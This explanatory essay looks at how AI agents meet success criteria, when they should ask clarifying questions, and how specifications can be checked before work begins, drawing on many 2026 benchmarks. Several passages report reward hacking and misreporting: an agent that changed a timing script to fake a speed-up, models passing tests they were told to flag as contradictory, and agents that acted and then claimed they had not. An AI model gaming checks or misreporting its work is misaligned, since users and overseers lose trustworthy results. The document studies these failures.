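The agent could also alter the timing script. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) describes an agent that had to make a matrix multiplication program four times faster. It made a superficial change to the program, cut the number of timed repetitions from ten to two, and added 50 milliseconds to the baseline. The script then reported a 5.1-fold speed-up, of which 4.7 was due to the timing changes.

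A criterion that is too strict would be "add a function called `get_cached_report`, change no other file, and keep the page's HTML identical to the last character". If the page is slow because the database lacks an index, this criterion rules out the best fix, which is in another file. Even a correct page would fail if it displays the time it loaded. To pass, an agent might make the page display a fixed time, so a criterion that is too strict can also encourage gaming.

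An adequate criterion might be:

- For 20 reports that the agent hasn't used in testing, opened from several accounts, all the figures appear within two seconds in at least 95% of loads.
- The figures match the database as it was at most five minutes earlier, and each account sees only what it could see before.
- The existing tests still pass, and the agent hasn't changed them or the timing script.
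- The agent may choose the method.

Testing with reports the agent hasn't seen prevents it from passing by saving a copy of one page. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) recommends a similar test, in which a genuine improvement should help about as much on equivalent data as on the original test data. It also notes that tailoring a program to a fixed workload can be good engineering. If everyone at the company opens the same report each morning, saving a copy is sensible, and the criterion should test that report instead.

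The existing tests protect the rest of the software. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *PerfAgent* that agents often test their optimisations narrowly, so the code is fast on the timed workload but may break elsewhere. When they added a step that ran the tests affected by each change, 53 of the 102 tasks in one benchmark had a build error or a failing test in the first round.

Someone who knows how people use the report has to choose the five-minute allowance. Figures that are five minutes old may be fine for a monthly review but useless to a team tracking a sale that ends in an hour. The criterion also doesn't limit running costs, so the user should set a budget if the fastest solution might need an expensive server.

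### Whether understanding intent is enough

Better models may seem to remove the need for all this. Someone who asks for a compiler clearly doesn't want a table of stored answers, so a model that acts on what the user means should ignore the loophole.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) examined this in *ImpossibleBench* by making the tests contradict the specification, so that an agent could pass only by violating it. In a simple illustration, the specification is for a function that recognises prime numbers, but the function passes a test only if it classifies 7 as not prime. In the main experiments, the researchers told agents to stop and explain any such conflict rather than adapt the code to pass. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected result was wrong, and 54% of those in which the tests contradicted each other. Since the agents had been told what to do, misunderstanding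 the user's intent is unlikely to explain most of these passes.

Clearer instructions sometimes helped a lot. On a set of simpler programming problems, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% with loose instructions to 1% with strict ones. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, a similar change reduced it only from 66% to 54%. Letting GPT-5 hand a faulty task to a person cut the rate from 54% to 9%, though the same option did much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

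Newer models still do this, but at very different rates. In *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), which used the simpler problems, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of the impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. When asked for a final report, the models admitted every such pass. The code confirms these admissions, so the models could at least recognise afterwards what they had done.

The objection is therefore partly right. Opus 5.5 seldom exploited a faulty test, and in SpecBench stronger models had smaller gaps. But GPT-5.6 Sol is much newer than GPT-5, and METR detected more cheating by it than by any earlier public model in the same harness. Wang and Huang say an agent will inevitably neglect unmeasured qualities. Their proof, however, assumes that the evaluation has some influence on the agent beyond the user's real aims ($\lambda > 0$), so it doesn't apply to an agent that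 shares those aims completely.

Even that agent would sometimes need an explicit criterion, because understanding why someone wants a faster page doesn't reveal how old the figures are allowed to be. The agent could also still fail an unfair test. If it fixed the problem behind the `get_annotation` test but gave its function a different name, the benchmark would record a failure.

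## When an agent should ask, and what

If an agent doesn't know how old the figures on a report page are allowed to be, it can ask the person who wants the page. To ask well, it must notice that the specification leaves something open, judge whether the open point matters enough to interrupt someone, and ask a question the user can answer. An agent may be able to do one of these but not the others. It might ask which font to use when the user doesn't care, or it might realise that the age of the figures matters but ask a sales manager to choose a cache invalidation policy.

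### Choosing between questions

Suppose a user writes "send the client the latest report". The agent finds reports for March and April, each as a PDF and as a spreadsheet. April's report still carries a draft label, so the user may mean March's. The agent considers four readings:

| Reading | Probability |
|---|---|
| April, PDF | 0.4 |
| April, spreadsheet | 0.3 |
| March, spreadsheet | 0.2 |
| March, PDF | 0.1 |

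The entropy of these probabilities is 1.85 bits. A question's expected information gain is the average amount by which the answer reduces that figure:

$$IG(q) = H - \sum_a P(a \mid q)\, H_a$$

Here $H$ is the entropy before the question, $P(a \mid q)$ is the chance of getting answer $a$ to question $q$, and $H_a$ is the entropy that remains after that answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the ideal clarifying question as the one that maximises this quantity.

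"PDF or spreadsheet?" splits the readings into two groups, each with a probability of 0.5. It leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty if the answer is PDF and 0.97 if it is spreadsheet, so the average gain is 1 bit, the most a question with two answers can yield. "April or March?" splits the readings 0.7 to 0.3 and gains 0.88 bits on average.

The format question therefore has the higher information gain. But suppose the client can open both formats and the user doesn't mind which one the agent sends. Asking about format is then worthless, because either format is equally good and the agent will still send April's report, which has a 0.7 chance of being right. Asking about the month raises that chance to 1. If correcting a wrong report takes 20 minutes, asking about the month saves six minutes on average, slightly more than the five minutes the question takes. The threshold for guessing also implies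 that the agent should ask, since 0.7 is below 0.75.

If the user cares about both month and format, the agent starts with a 0.4 chance of being right. If it asks a question with two possible answers, it can then pick the most likely reading that fits the user's answer. Its chance of being right becomes the sum of the initial probabilities of the two readings it might pick, which is 0.7 for the format question and 0.6 for the month question. The agent could also list the four files and ask which one to send, which removes all 1.85 bits of uncertainty with one question. When the candidates fit in a short list, there is little reason to limit the question to two answers.

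### What a tool for asking recovers

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, measured what asking is worth by removing information from tasks that agents could already do. They took the tasks from MCP-Atlas, in which agents call tools from many services, TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software company, and SWE-Bench Pro. A language model split each prompt into pieces, such as a file name or a threshold. It gave each piece two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1: criticality (whether a wrong value would ruin the task) and guessability (whether the agent could recover the right one). A piece's priority for removal was

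$$\text{criticality} \times (1 - \text{guessability})$$

The required name of an output file scores 1, because the agent can't find it in the environment. The name of an input file scores 0.5 if the agent might find it by listing a folder.

The software could delete a piece of a prompt, replace it with a vague phrase, or replace it with a generic one. For example, one prompt asked for spreadsheet headers in sky blue and gave the exact colour code. The deleted version asks only for a change of background colour, the vague version asks for "a specific shade of blue", and the generic version asks for "an appropriate color". The final benchmark contains 285 prompts made by deletion, each missing one or two pieces.

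Pu and colleagues didn't judge from the wording whether a gap mattered. They ran agents on each weakened prompt several times and classified it by what happened:

| Class | Results of the repeated runs |
|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | Every run failed |
| Divergent | Some runs succeeded, and the runs ended in different states |
| Benign | Every run reached the same successful end |

They discarded prompts that had become different but complete tasks. For example, if "find all users between 18 and 34" becomes "find all users", an agent that lists every user has completed the new task.

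Running the task is a better test than reading the prompt, but the labels depend on which agents ran it and how often. If three runs decide the label, an agent with a 30% chance of finishing a task will fail all three about a third of the time, making the task look outcome-critical. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the coding tasks labeled outcome-critical without asking any questions, while GPT-5.2 solved none.

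In the main experiment, agents attempted each prompt three times, and a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. Some agents had a tool for questioning a simulated user, who revealed the missing pieces when asked about them and otherwise told the agent to use its judgement. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 100% of the original tasks. With one piece missing, it solved 60.5% without the tool and 13.2 points more with it. With two pieces missing, it solved 38.7% without the tool and 41.9 points more with it. Pu and colleagues suggest that the tool helped more when two pieces were missing because the user had more to supply. Agents may also notice a larger gap more easily.

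The 13.2-point gain from asking is imprecise, because the percentages imply that it comes from five prompts out of the 38 that had one piece missing. The perfect baseline also reflects how the tasks were selected. Pu and colleagues kept only those that Opus 4.5 and two other models had each solved at least once. A second attempt at the full prompts might have scored below 100% too, which would account for some of the drop.

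Sorting the same tasks by class shows more clearly where asking pays. These are Opus 4.5's results on MCP-Atlas:

| Class | Prompts | Solved without asking | Solved with the asking tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | 50 | 14% | 70% |
| Divergent | 30 | 73% | 77% |
| Benign | 20 | 90% | 100% |

Nearly all the benefit came from asking about the gaps that made agents fail every time. An agent that could recognise those gaps would get most of that benefit by asking questions on half of these prompts.

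Asking recovered less on the other benchmarks. Averaged over models, success on MCP-Atlas fell from 96% to 44%, then rose to 73% with the tool. On TheAgentCompany it fell from 66% to 30% and rose only to 37%, and on SWE-Bench Pro it fell from 91% to 73% and rose to 79%. The size of these drops depends on the mix of prompts Pu and colleagues chose, so it doesn't show how much ordinary users lose by leaving things out.

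### Vague words can hide a gap

Before settling on deletion, Pu and colleagues tried all three kinds of removal on about 230 versions of the office tasks, with Gemini 3 Flash as the agent. It solved 29.6% when the detail was deleted, 27.5% when a generic phrase replaced it and 19.2% when a vague one did. They suggest that a phrase such as "the file" leads an agent to make a confident assumption, whereas a deletion may let it notice that something is missing. On AM-Bench, by contrast, success was lower after deletion than after blurring.

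Other evidence suggests that vagueness is harder to notice. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) gave programming problems to GPT-4o, now an old model. It solved 89% when the instructions were clear, about 10% when they lacked the goal or a technical requirement, and 6.7% when a vague term replaced a precise one. The gap between the last two figures is slight. The percentages seem to come from the 164 problems of HumanEval, a standard test, so the gap would be only five or six problems.

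*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a larger difference among agents. It uses 263 pairs of tasks, in which one task is sound and the other is the same task with a single change that should make the agent refuse or ask. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it acts on the sound task and holds back on the other, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The published scores of the 17 models average 51% on pairs in which the faulty request lacked a necessary detail, but only 39% on pairs in which the requested action was ambiguous. For example, an instruction to "finalise" an email could mean saving it or sending it, and the agent can easily do either.

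These results are compatible with AM-Bench's, because its agents got no answers and deleting a detail removes more information than wording it vaguely. A user who hasn't settled a detail would probably do better to write "I haven't decided on the colour" than to ask for "an appropriate colour".

### Too many questions and too few

The models in LHAW differed widely in how often they asked questions. Each cell below gives the share of runs in which the model asked a question and the change in the percentage of tasks solved when it had the tool.

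| Model | MCP-Atlas | TheAgentCompany | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97%, +32.0 | 87%, +6.5 | 81%, +22.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73%, +31.0 | 48%, +7.1 | Not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73%, +32.0 | 79%, +5.9 | 11%, 0.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63%, +26.0 | 18%, +4.8 | 12%, +4.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50%, +21.0 | 32%, +4.2 | 0%, −1.0 |

On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked questions in almost every run and asked more of them each time. A language model reviewed the runs containing questions and judged that GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of those runs, compared with 8% to 22% for the other models.

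On SWE-Bench Pro, however, the same readiness to ask helped. GPT-5.2 was the only model that asked often, and it solved 91% of the weakened tasks, slightly more than the 88% it had solved with full prompts. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Coding agents may be used to finding what they need in the repository, and Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% of the tasks that way, without a user's help. But its score did not improve when a user was available to supply the missing information.

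An agent can ask many questions and still not ask the ones it needs to. In a post about the benchmark, Pu, Lee and Denton (2026) say that models that seldom asked unnecessary questions were much more likely to go ahead on wrong assumptions. But the published rates of asking too little differ less than that suggests, ranging from 21% for GPT-5.2 to 31% for Gemini 3 Flash. These rates cover only runs with at least one question, so they omit runs in which the agent should have asked but asked nothing.

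### Asking before acting

An agent can also ask too late. Liu and colleagues describe a request to cancel a flight and rebook, with rebooking instructions that contradict each other. Seven models followed the steps in the order given and pointed out the contradiction only after cancelling the flight, which could leave the traveller without a seat. An agent that checked every later step before taking the first irreversible one would have found the problem while the booking still existed.

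On tasks where an agent should have held back, it did so and explained why in 59.9% of runs, and went ahead in 19.7%. In another 17.8%, it took no wrong action but didn't properly refuse or ask, so the user wouldn't have known what was needed. In the remaining 2.6%, the agent acted and then claimed it hadn't, which is the worst outcome for a user who relies on the closing message.

Some problems appeared only during the work, for example when two sources disagreed. In 74% of the failures on such tasks, the agent carried on after a tool had returned the warning sign, so the cause was not a failure to look. Agents were also no more careful when a task would change something. They correctly held back in 58.5% of those cases, compared with 61.8% of the cases that called only for a report. Ji and colleagues similarly found that hints of greater damage barely affected whether agents acted.

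The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got credit for 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 for 59.4%. Gemini completed more of the sound tasks, while Opus held back more often on the faulty ones. Each model attempted each task only once, and the newest models tested were Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Newer models may do better, as they did when Zhao and colleagues showed them two matching reservations.

### Questions a user can answer

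A question is useful only if the user can answer it. In the example with four reports, asking which file to send yields 1.85 bits if the user knows. If only one user in three knew, the expected gain would be about 0.6 bits, and the agent would do better to ask a question that every user can answer.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this by removing information from reports of software problems. A separate model read each shortened report and wrote questions, a simulated user answered them from the full report, and a coding agent then tried to fix the problem. They counted a question as answerable if the answer was in the full report but not in the shortened one. This is only a rough measure of what a real user could answer, because someone who didn't mention a software version could usually look it up.

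The questions users could answer tended to be about something they could see, copy or run. "Share the stack trace" (the list of function calls that led to an error) is answerable, but "what is the middleware execution order?" usually isn't. A user can say which version of Python is installed but not which version would be best.

The researchers trained a small model, CLARITI, to write such questions. The table gives the results on 250 reports.

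| Who wrote the questions | Problems solved | Questions per problem | Share answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 | |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 41.6% | 0 | |

CLARITI and GPT-5 are effectively tied, since the 1.2-point difference between them is three problems. But CLARITI asked three questions each time, while GPT-5 asked five. Roughly one of CLARITI's questions had an answer, compared with nearly two of GPT-5's, so CLARITI's advantage seems to lie in what it asked about. About 26% of its questions concerned the error itself, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. In a separate analysis of 700 shortened reports, information about the error had the strongest association with success, although the uncertainty was too large to rank the types of information firmly.

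Sometimes the best choice was not to ask. For one problem reported in a plotting library, CLARITI asked nothing, while GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions and GPT-5 nano asked only for things the report already contained.

It is less clear whether an agent should ask its questions together or one at a time. ClarEval favours asking them together. It tested eleven coding agents on programming problems with a scripted user and counted the turns they took to obtain each missing detail. GPT5-Coder recovered 95% of the details, on average by turn 1.5, because it tended to ask about several at once. Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64%, on average by turn 2.4. It would ask about the data type, wait for a reply, and only later ask about the sort order. All the agents' instructions encouraged them to clarify, so ClarEval doesn't show how often they would ask unprompted. The software around the model also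 mattered. With GPT-5, Codex recovered 75% of the details and Aider, another coding tool, recovered 40%.

LHAW, on the other hand, treats compound questions as a fault, and the reviewing model found at least one quality fault in 97% of the runs in which GPT-5.2 asked questions. The difference may be in how the questions are written. A message with three numbered questions, each with a short answer, interrupts the user once. So does a single question about the build commands, the configuration and any custom scripts, but the user has to separate its parts and may answer only some of them.

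### Training agents to ask

Telling a model to clarify doesn't make it selective about when to ask. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) tested this on questions about financial tables, some of which were ambiguous. A Qwen2.5 model prompted to always ask a question first did so, and its answers were worse than when it never asked. When the prompt let it choose, it asked for clarification on 33% of the ambiguous queries and 41% of the clear ones.

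The CIGAsk training method rewards a model separately for when it asks and for what it asks. A run gets a bonus of 0.3 if it asks about an ambiguous query, and loses 0.3 if it doesn't ask about an ambiguous query or asks about a clear one. Answering a clear query directly gets no bonus or penalty. The method requires training data in which the ambiguous queries are already labelled.

The reward for what the model asks measures how much the user's reply $r$ helps a fixed copy of the model to predict the correct answer $y$:

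$$\log P(y \mid r) - \log P(y \mid \text{no reply})$$

If the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.6, the log probability rises by $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. A reply that only repeats the query adds nothing. In one example, a user requests an operating loss figure without giving the year. An untrained model asked "Could you provide more context?", received a restatement of the query and gave a wrong total. The trained model asked which period the user meant and got the right figure.

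The two rewards had different effects, as the results for different combinations show. All four versions also received a reward for the accuracy of the final answer, and the score measures how much the answer's words overlap with those of the correct one.

| Extra reward | Score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| What to ask | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
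| When to ask | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Both | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

A model rewarded only for correct answers seldom learned to ask. Rewarding both answering and asking gave the best answers, but many of the resulting model's questions would be unnecessary. In the training data, 16% of queries were ambiguous. At that rate, the model would ask roughly 14 questions about ambiguous queries and 22 about clear ones for every 100 queries, so about 60% of its questions would be needless. As with missing limits, false alarms can outnumber useful questions when most requests are clear.

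These were single exchanges with small models, and each version was trained once. Deng and colleagues applied a similar reward to agents that use tools in tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark. They trained a separate model to monitor the agent's tool calls and decide whether to ask the customer a question. The model was rewarded for how much the probability it assigned to the customer's true goal rose, and it received zero for not asking. Training reduced its questions from 4.2 to 1.3 per task. The agent succeeded in 15.4% of tasks without this model, 14.9% with the untrained version and 17.8% with the trained one.

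The gain is small and may be partly due to chance, particularly as one of the two test sets had only 50 tasks. Across five agents, though, the trained questioner raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3%. A well-phrased question can still ask about something that makes no difference, and average success fell to 13.2% when a language model instead rewarded questions for their apparent quality.

Rewards for asking are success criteria too, so a model can game them. If a simulated customer reveals the goal in reply to any question, the model learns to ask generic ones, so Deng and colleagues used a strict customer who gave details only when a question was specific and relevant. A reward for answerability would similarly encourage questions whose answers are already in the report, because those are very easy to answer. For CLARITI, Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore checked each set of questions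 for repetition first, then for stock questions, then for answerability, and finally for relevance to the repair. A set that failed one check received no reward and didn't reach the next.

Dropping the answerability check lowered CLARITI's success rate from 36.8% to 24.4%, and dropping the relevance check lowered it to 32.0%. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the coding agent's prompt. That may explain part of the larger drop, but the version without the answerability check still asked answerable questions 34% of the time, the same as GPT-5 nano, which had a higher success rate, so training changed more than how often the questions were answerable.

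### What asking costs the user

According to Pu and colleagues, a question interrupts the person who has to answer it and holds up the work until the answer arrives, and too many questions reduce the user's trust. To see whether agents take these effects into account, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 different things about the user in 300 runs on MCP-Atlas. They measured progress as the share of each task's requirements that the agent met.

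| What the prompt said about the user | Questions | Gain in progress |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Working on other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Sitting with the agent, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

The returns from extra questions fall quickly. Giving the agent no description of the user, rather than describing the user as busy, added 62 questions and 6.6 points, equivalent to about 20 whole tasks over 300 runs. If each answer takes five minutes, that is 16 minutes of the user's time per task gained. Describing the user as sitting waiting added another 80 questions but only 2.3 points, or 58 minutes per task gained. Those 80 questions are worthwhile only if a failed task would waste more than an hour. One sentence about the user's availability was enough to change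 how many questions the agent asked.

Asking too many questions can also make the agent's work worse. When Deng and colleagues varied the number of questions allowed, the success rate rose from about 15% with no questions to over 21% at a moderate limit, then levelled off or fell. They suggest that the extra exchanges distract the agent.

The delay caused by questions depends more on when an agent asks them than on how many it asks. An agent that stops at two in the morning and gets its answer at nine has lost seven hours, even if the reply took the user one minute. It can reduce the delay by asking every question it can foresee before the user leaves. Some gaps appear only once the work has begun, and while the agent waits for an answer about those, it can continue with work that doesn't depend on it.

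Users who approve by habit are a different problem, and simulated users can't reveal it. They answer at once, never tire and read every question, whereas the users who accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests may not have read them all. Suppose an agent proposes its best guess, which is right with probability $p$, and the user approves without reading with probability $h$. If a user who does read always catches a mistake, asking for confirmation pays when

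$$(1 - h)(1 - p) \times L > c$$

where $L$ is again the loss from a wrong action and $c$ the cost of asking. For the irreplaceable branch, where a guess at 0.85 would lose 300 minutes on average, a confirmation saves only 30 of them if the user approves nine requests in ten without reading. It is still worth the five minutes it takes, but it leaves most of the danger in place.

Asking less often about harmless actions may lower $h$, because the remaining requests are more likely to deserve attention. The wording of a request also matters, since a question like "Delete the version 2 branch?" makes it easy to just say yes. The agent can instead ask, "Which branch should I delete, version 1 or version 2? Version 2 has changes that exist nowhere else." The user then has to choose a branch, and has the fact that should decide the choice.

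## How a specification can be checked before the work is done

Nobody will ask the user which branch to delete unless somebody notices that the request fits more than one. Five kinds of check can help find such gaps before an agent changes anything. Early checks matter most when mistakes are expensive to fix. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates from engineering projects that fixing a faulty requirement costs about eight times as much during design as at the start, and over 1,500 times as much once the system is operating. The ratio is much smaller when the user can undo the agent's work.

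| Check | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Reading against criteria | The text and a list of rules | Suspect words and missing details |
| Independent interpretation | The text and a copy of the data | Several results to compare |
| Confirmation by example | Cases on which the readings differ | The user's verdict on each case |
| Formal translation | The text and some sample results | A formula that a program can check |
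| Preview | A finished plan and the current data | A list of objects and changes to approve |

The checks are listed roughly in order of increasing effort. A preview comes last because it needs a finished plan, though it often takes less of a person's time than a formula does.

Suppose an agent has access to the records of a company with 2,000 open customer accounts, and someone tells it to "archive inactive customer accounts". Each check finds a different kind of gap in this instruction.

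### Reading against criteria

The international requirements standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, *Systems and software engineering* (2018), distinguishes verifying a requirement, which means confirming that it is well formed, from validating it, which means confirming that it describes the system people want. Checking a text against criteria is mostly verification, so a requirement can pass and still describe the wrong thing.

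The *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (International Council on Systems Engineering, INCOSE, 2023) lists nine characteristics of a good requirement and 42 rules for achieving them. Some rules warn against particular words and phrases, including vague adjectives ("appropriate", "sufficient"), escape clauses ("where possible"), open-ended lists ("etc.") and indefinite time words ("eventually", "latest"). Other rules, such as defining every term and giving measurable targets, need more judgement.

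A few of the rules suit agents less well. INCOSE advises against "not", which is often the clearest way to state a limit. It also prefers "the" to "a", but "the" doesn't help in a phrase like "the old release branch" if nobody has defined which branch that is.

*Requirements smells* are signs of possible defects in a text. *Rapid quality assurance with Requirements Smells* (2016) derived a set of smells, including loopholes, superlatives and vague pronouns, from the language criteria in standard 29148. *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026) separates harmless smells from those likely to cause misunderstandings, so that reviewers can deal with the harmful ones first.

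A program that searched the instruction "archive inactive customer accounts" for the words on INCOSE's lists would find none. A person applying the other rules would notice that "inactive" has no measurable threshold and "archive" has no definition. Suppose the user then changes the instruction to "archive customer accounts with no activity for 12 months" and defines archiving as marking the account as archived and blocking sign-in.

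Language models can apply these criteria too, but not very accurately. Shefa and colleagues asked ten models to assess 13 requirements for a robotic device on the International Space Station and compared the results with the agreed judgements of three members of the research team. Each model assessed the set 100 times. In the median run, Claude Opus 4.7 found 33% of the faults and wrongly flagged 11% of the points that had none. GPT-5 found 47% but wrongly flagged 24%. The newer GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5, finding 30% and wrongly flagging 25%. The paper's abstract gives the best Anthropic model's figures as 47% found and 11% wrongly flagged, but in the results the 47% is GPT-5's and the 11% is Claude Opus 4.7's.

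When checking for ambiguity, Opus 4.7 typically missed half of the ambiguous requirements and flagged a third of the unambiguous ones. The published rates imply that four requirements were ambiguous and nine weren't, so a typical run would flag two correctly and three wrongly. The model never identified an unnecessary requirement, and it missed about nine in ten of the incorrect ones. Those faults depend on what the project needs, so they are hard to detect from the wording.

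The sample of 13 requirements was small, and the prompt gave the models no worked examples. Models did better on cruder faults. On 20 requirements that novices had written within a 20-minute limit, GPT-5 found 61% of the faults with 3% false alarms.

In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested ambiguity detection on a larger scale. They rewrote 1,304 short programming tasks to introduce ambiguity, then asked models whether the original and rewritten versions were ambiguous. Only about half of the texts that the models flagged as ambiguous were. Each comparison seems to have used equal numbers of clear and ambiguous texts, so a model that flagged every text would have scored the same. Claude 3.5 flagged nearly every text. On one set of texts with ambiguous grammar, it reported a problem without locating it 73.2% of the time, and located or explained the problem only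 25.0% of the time. The models date from 2023 to January 2025, so newer ones may do better.

A model's approval is also weak evidence that a text is clear. In *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code* (2026), human reviewers found smells in 24.5% of the requirements that a model had labelled free of them. Many of these smells were structural, such as several demands in one sentence, and may have been harmless. Adding a human reviewer may not solve the problem, since *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* reports that language models had a negative effect on requirements inspection.

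Yang and colleagues count a text as ambiguous only if two plausible readings give different outputs for some input. This suggests that a user should ask a model for two plausible readings and a case in which they lead to different results, rather than ask whether the text is ambiguous. A model can still invent an implausible reading, but the user can judge a specific case much more easily than a general warning.

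### Comparing independent interpretations

*ClarifyGPT* (2023) checks a specification for ambiguity by having a model write several programs from it and running them all on the same inputs. If the outputs are identical, it treats the specification as clear and uses one of the programs. If they differ, it groups the programs by output and has the model write clarifying questions based on one program from each group.

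An agent can do the same for the customer accounts without archiving anything. In each of ten separate runs, it writes a database query that selects the accounts to archive, and the harness runs the query with read-only access. Suppose that in nine runs the agent takes "no activity" to mean no logins and selects 412 accounts, while in the other it takes the phrase to mean no orders and selects 655. The two lists share 380 accounts, so 32 + 275 = 307 accounts appear on only one list. The revised instruction had a measurable threshold but didn't define "activity".

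Ten runs could easily have missed this. If each run independently takes a reading with probability $q$, the probability that $n$ runs all miss it is

$$(1-q)^n$$

If a model takes a particular reading one time in ten, the probability that ten runs all miss it is $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. Getting that probability below 5% would take 29 runs. If the check misses the reading, an agent that then does the task once still has a one-in-ten chance of acting on it. When a mistake would be serious, the agent should therefore run the exact query the user reviewed instead of interpreting the instruction again.

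Disagreement can also come from ordinary mistakes. Yang and colleagues had models write five programs for each text and compared which tests each pair of programs passed. On one set of tasks, 14% of GPT-4's pairs conflicted when the text was clear and 28% when it was ambiguous. For DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 7% and 17%. If one run in ten adopted a different reading, two runs would disagree over it $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 18\%$ of the time, only slightly more than GPT-4's 14% on clear texts.

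Using different models might reveal more readings, since they may not default to the same ones, but it also adds noise. On a harder set of tasks, programs written by different models conflicted in 51% of pairs when the text was clear and 57% when it was ambiguous. How the programs differ is therefore more informative than how often they do. If two account lists differ because one counts logins and the other counts orders, the user has a real choice to make, but if they differ because of a mistyped date, there is only a mistake to fix.

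Comparing complete runs of an agent takes many resources, because each run needs its own disposable copy of the environment. Comparing only the objects that each run would act on takes fewer. Pu and colleagues address a related question, whether a detail matters, by removing the detail and rerunning the task.

Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than disagreement, because all the runs may share the same default, as in the earlier experiment with incomplete Python problems. Adding runs won't reveal a reading the model never takes, since $q$ is zero for that reading.

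The same problem affects attempts to repair a text automatically. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) presents SpecFix, which rewrites a text so that the sampled programs agree with each other and with any examples in the text. The examples provide some evidence of what the user meant. Without them, SpecFix could rewrite the customer instruction to say "no logins", and all ten runs would agree even if the user cared about orders.

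### Letting the user choose between examples

People may find it easier to judge a particular case than to define a general rule. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced TiCoder, which uses this to clarify programming requests. A model writes several candidate programs and some tests, each pairing an input with an expected output. TiCoder shows the user one test, favouring those that some candidates pass and others fail. The user can approve it, reject it or call it undefined, meaning that the program isn't meant to handle that input. TiCoder then discards the candidates that conflict with the answer and may show another test.

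*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to find the elements that two lists share. The user approves a test in which [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] give [2,3], but rejects one in which [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] give [2,2]. The rejection shows that each shared element should appear only once, a requirement missing from the request.

TiCoder usually needed few questions. On two sets of short Python problems, its first test matched the user's intention for 61% and 73% of problems. Within ten tests, those figures rose to 87% and 96%. Lahiri reports a later study with 15 professional developers, in which the share of AI-written code that participants judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. They also found the work less mentally demanding. The effect was large, but the study was small and used short benchmark problems, so it provides little evidence about changes to a live database.

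One version of TiCoder, described in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), also lets users type the correct output when they reject a test. This gives the software more information, but users can make mistakes in what they type. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) found that people were highly accurate on multiple-choice questions but made various errors when they wrote expected outputs themselves. An agent should therefore usually offer users possible results to choose from.

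For the customer accounts, the 307 disputed customers are a ready supply of examples. The agent picks one from each side of the disagreement:

| Customer | Last login | Last order | If activity means logins | If activity means orders | User's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northgate | 14 months ago | Last week, by phone | Archive | Keep | Keep |
| Bell & Son | Yesterday | Two years ago | Keep | Archive | Keep |

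Neither reading fits both answers. The user wants to archive customers who have neither logged in nor ordered, so only the 380 accounts on both lists should be archived. This reading appeared in none of the ten runs. If the agent had instead asked "Do you mean logins or orders?", both choices would have been wrong, and a hurried user might have picked one.

Two cases with two possible answers each allow four patterns of answers, and the two candidate readings match only two of them. If the answers form either of the other patterns, both readings are wrong and the agent has to propose new ones.

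Examples are less efficient for finding a number. If the cutoff could be any whole number of months from 1 to 24, the agent might need five yes-or-no cases to identify it, since $\log_2 24 \approx 4.6$. Asking the user for the number takes one question. Examples work best when the user can recognise the right result but might not think of the rule behind it.

People can also use the method for tasks where the order of actions matters. *Distill* (2026) guides people to refine their instructions to a robot using traces, which are example sequences of what the robot might do. For an agent that archives accounts, a trace could show whether it emails a customer before or after blocking the account.

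But examples reveal only differences that somebody has thought to generate. If every candidate treats customers with unpaid invoices like everyone else, TiCoder's method provides no reason to choose such a customer as a test. A user can also approve a wrong example or reject a right one. A test that is too strict will exclude correct work, as some of SWE-bench's did.

### Translating the text into a formula

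A formal specification states conditions that a program can check. A precondition must hold before the work starts, and a postcondition must hold when it ends. For the customer accounts, one precondition is that the company's records of logins and orders cover all of the past 12 months. If the company started recording logins only eight months ago, a customer who last logged in ten months ago would wrongly appear inactive.

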